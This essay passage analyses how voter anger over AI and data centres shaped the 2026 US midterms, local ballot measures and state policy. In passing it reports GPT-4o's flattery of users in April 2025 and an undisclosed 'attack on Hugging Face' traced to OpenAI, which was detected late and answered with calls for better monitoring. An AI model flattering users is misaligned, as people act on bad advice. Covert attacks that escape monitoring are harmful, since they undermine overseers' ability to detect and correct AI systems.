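The NBC question let voters call any number of issues major. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major issue, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). AI ranked 11th of the 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). The 1% figure comes from a Republican polling firm, whose founder also said voters wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) describes similar agreement across the parties in the Quinnipiac poll.

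So most voters had a view on AI, but very few put it first. An issue like that can still decide a close race. If 1% of voters switch from one party to the other, the gap between the parties changes by two percentage points. But the 1% in Cygnal's poll may have included many people who would have voted Democratic anyway. The researchers in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats even after accounting for party loyalty and ideology. This suggests the issue helped the party, though opponents may differ from other voters in ways the researchers didn't measure.

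In early exit poll results from the US midterms, President Trump's approval stood at 38%, and about six in ten voters said he was a factor in their vote. This makes it hard to believe an investment analyst's view, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, that the result looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

Local ballot measures give a clearer picture than candidate elections because people voted on particular restrictions. Ballotpedia counted 41 contests related to data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Another count has 46 of 47, as trackers don't agree on what to include. The one measure that voters rejected, in Harwood, North Dakota, also covered other industrial projects. More than half the contests were in Ohio, and opponents had presumably organised in places where they expected to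 win. But 76% of voters in NBC's exit poll also opposed a new data centre in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. For some people, a local data centre measure was probably the only chance to vote on AI.

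### Whether policy followed

The clearest change came before the election, in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. When a campaign group found that some permits were still going out, the state shut down the automatic system that issued them. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a full moratorium.

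Two years after his veto, Newsom told California's authorities to draw up new safety proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for frontier models. He did this shortly after the attack on Hugging Face and warnings from people inside the industry, so public opinion may not have been the main reason.

Elsewhere, governments have ignored public opinion for years or moved against it. The European Union postponed some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, although a majority in each of the seven EU countries in the 11-country survey wanted an AI regulator. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, list American bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and personal data that failed after the closed Senate forums of 2023, despite support from both parties. They partly blame the secrecy, which kept the press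 and the public from learning much about the proposals or why they were needed. Chuck Schumer, who ran the forums, blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

It is too early to know what the midterms will change, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. By the end of November, Senator John Hickenlooper had called for the next majority leader to have a "day one plan for responsible regulation", and Hickok and Rotenberg had asked for public hearings and a timetable for legislation. Days after the vote, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas, which would increase the pressure to build them at home. Analysts thought that tighter rules were more likely than broad bans and that companies might build in other states instead.

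Almost all of this public reaction concerns where companies build data centers. A moratorium on new data centers in Texas might slow AI development if other states followed, because training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. If they don't, companies can train the same models in another state, with the same safeguards or lack of them.

### Why anger can still help

The best argument for heeding public reaction, even if it is a poor measure of danger, is that experts can identify a danger without being able to make anyone act on it. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Congress held hearings and forums but passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Abbott had no such warning from experts about data centres, but he changed his policy within months because voters were angry.

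Public anger can win votes for a reform that specialists have already prepared, as it did for American drug law. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his bill for stricter regulation was close to failing. Then Americans learned that thalidomide had caused birth defects, and Congress passed the bill that autumn without a single vote against it. Its best-known provision required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it, which had little to do with birth defects.

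On this view, people don't have to understand a danger correctly, as long as somebody competent has a good proposal ready when they get angry. But public anger can just as easily build support for a bad proposal. Angry people may also attack individuals. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and someone fired 13 bullets into the house of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data centre. An official who fears for his family may give in to the people who frighten him or quit, and neither response depends much on how dangerous AI is.

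### Four conditions

Public anger is most likely to reduce a danger when people can see the harm, know who caused it, have a remedy and still have time to use it. Harms that meet all four conditions tend to be local or easy to reverse.

| Case | Visible harm | Clear culprit | Available remedy | Time to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, in shared screenshots | OpenAI | Restore the earlier version | Yes, though some people had already acted on its advice |
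| A planned data centre | Yes, at existing sites | The company that wants to build it | Refuse permission | Yes, until construction starts |
| Office jobs lost to AI | Only partly, since other causes look similar | Disputed | Disputed | Perhaps, if people act early |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Not until the victim disclosed it | OpenAI, once somebody had traced it | Better monitoring and outside evaluators | Only for future attacks |
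| A pathogen made with AI's help | Only after people fall ill | Possibly nobody can tell | No way to recall it | Probably not |

When some of the conditions are missing, people may direct their anger at whatever target is available. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said at the event Mills covered that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing". He said they felt that the world was spinning faster and that they had less and less control over it. People can't hold a local vote on that, but a data centre has a known location and owner, and they can oppose its planning application.

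Before the election, neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In a March NBC poll, 19% of voters said the Democrats would deal with it better, 20% said the Republicans and 33% said neither. A politician seeking those voters could offer a rule on testing or incident reporting, as well as a ban on a local data center. The rule would be harder to explain at a public meeting, and voters would never see its success, though they would see the ban's.
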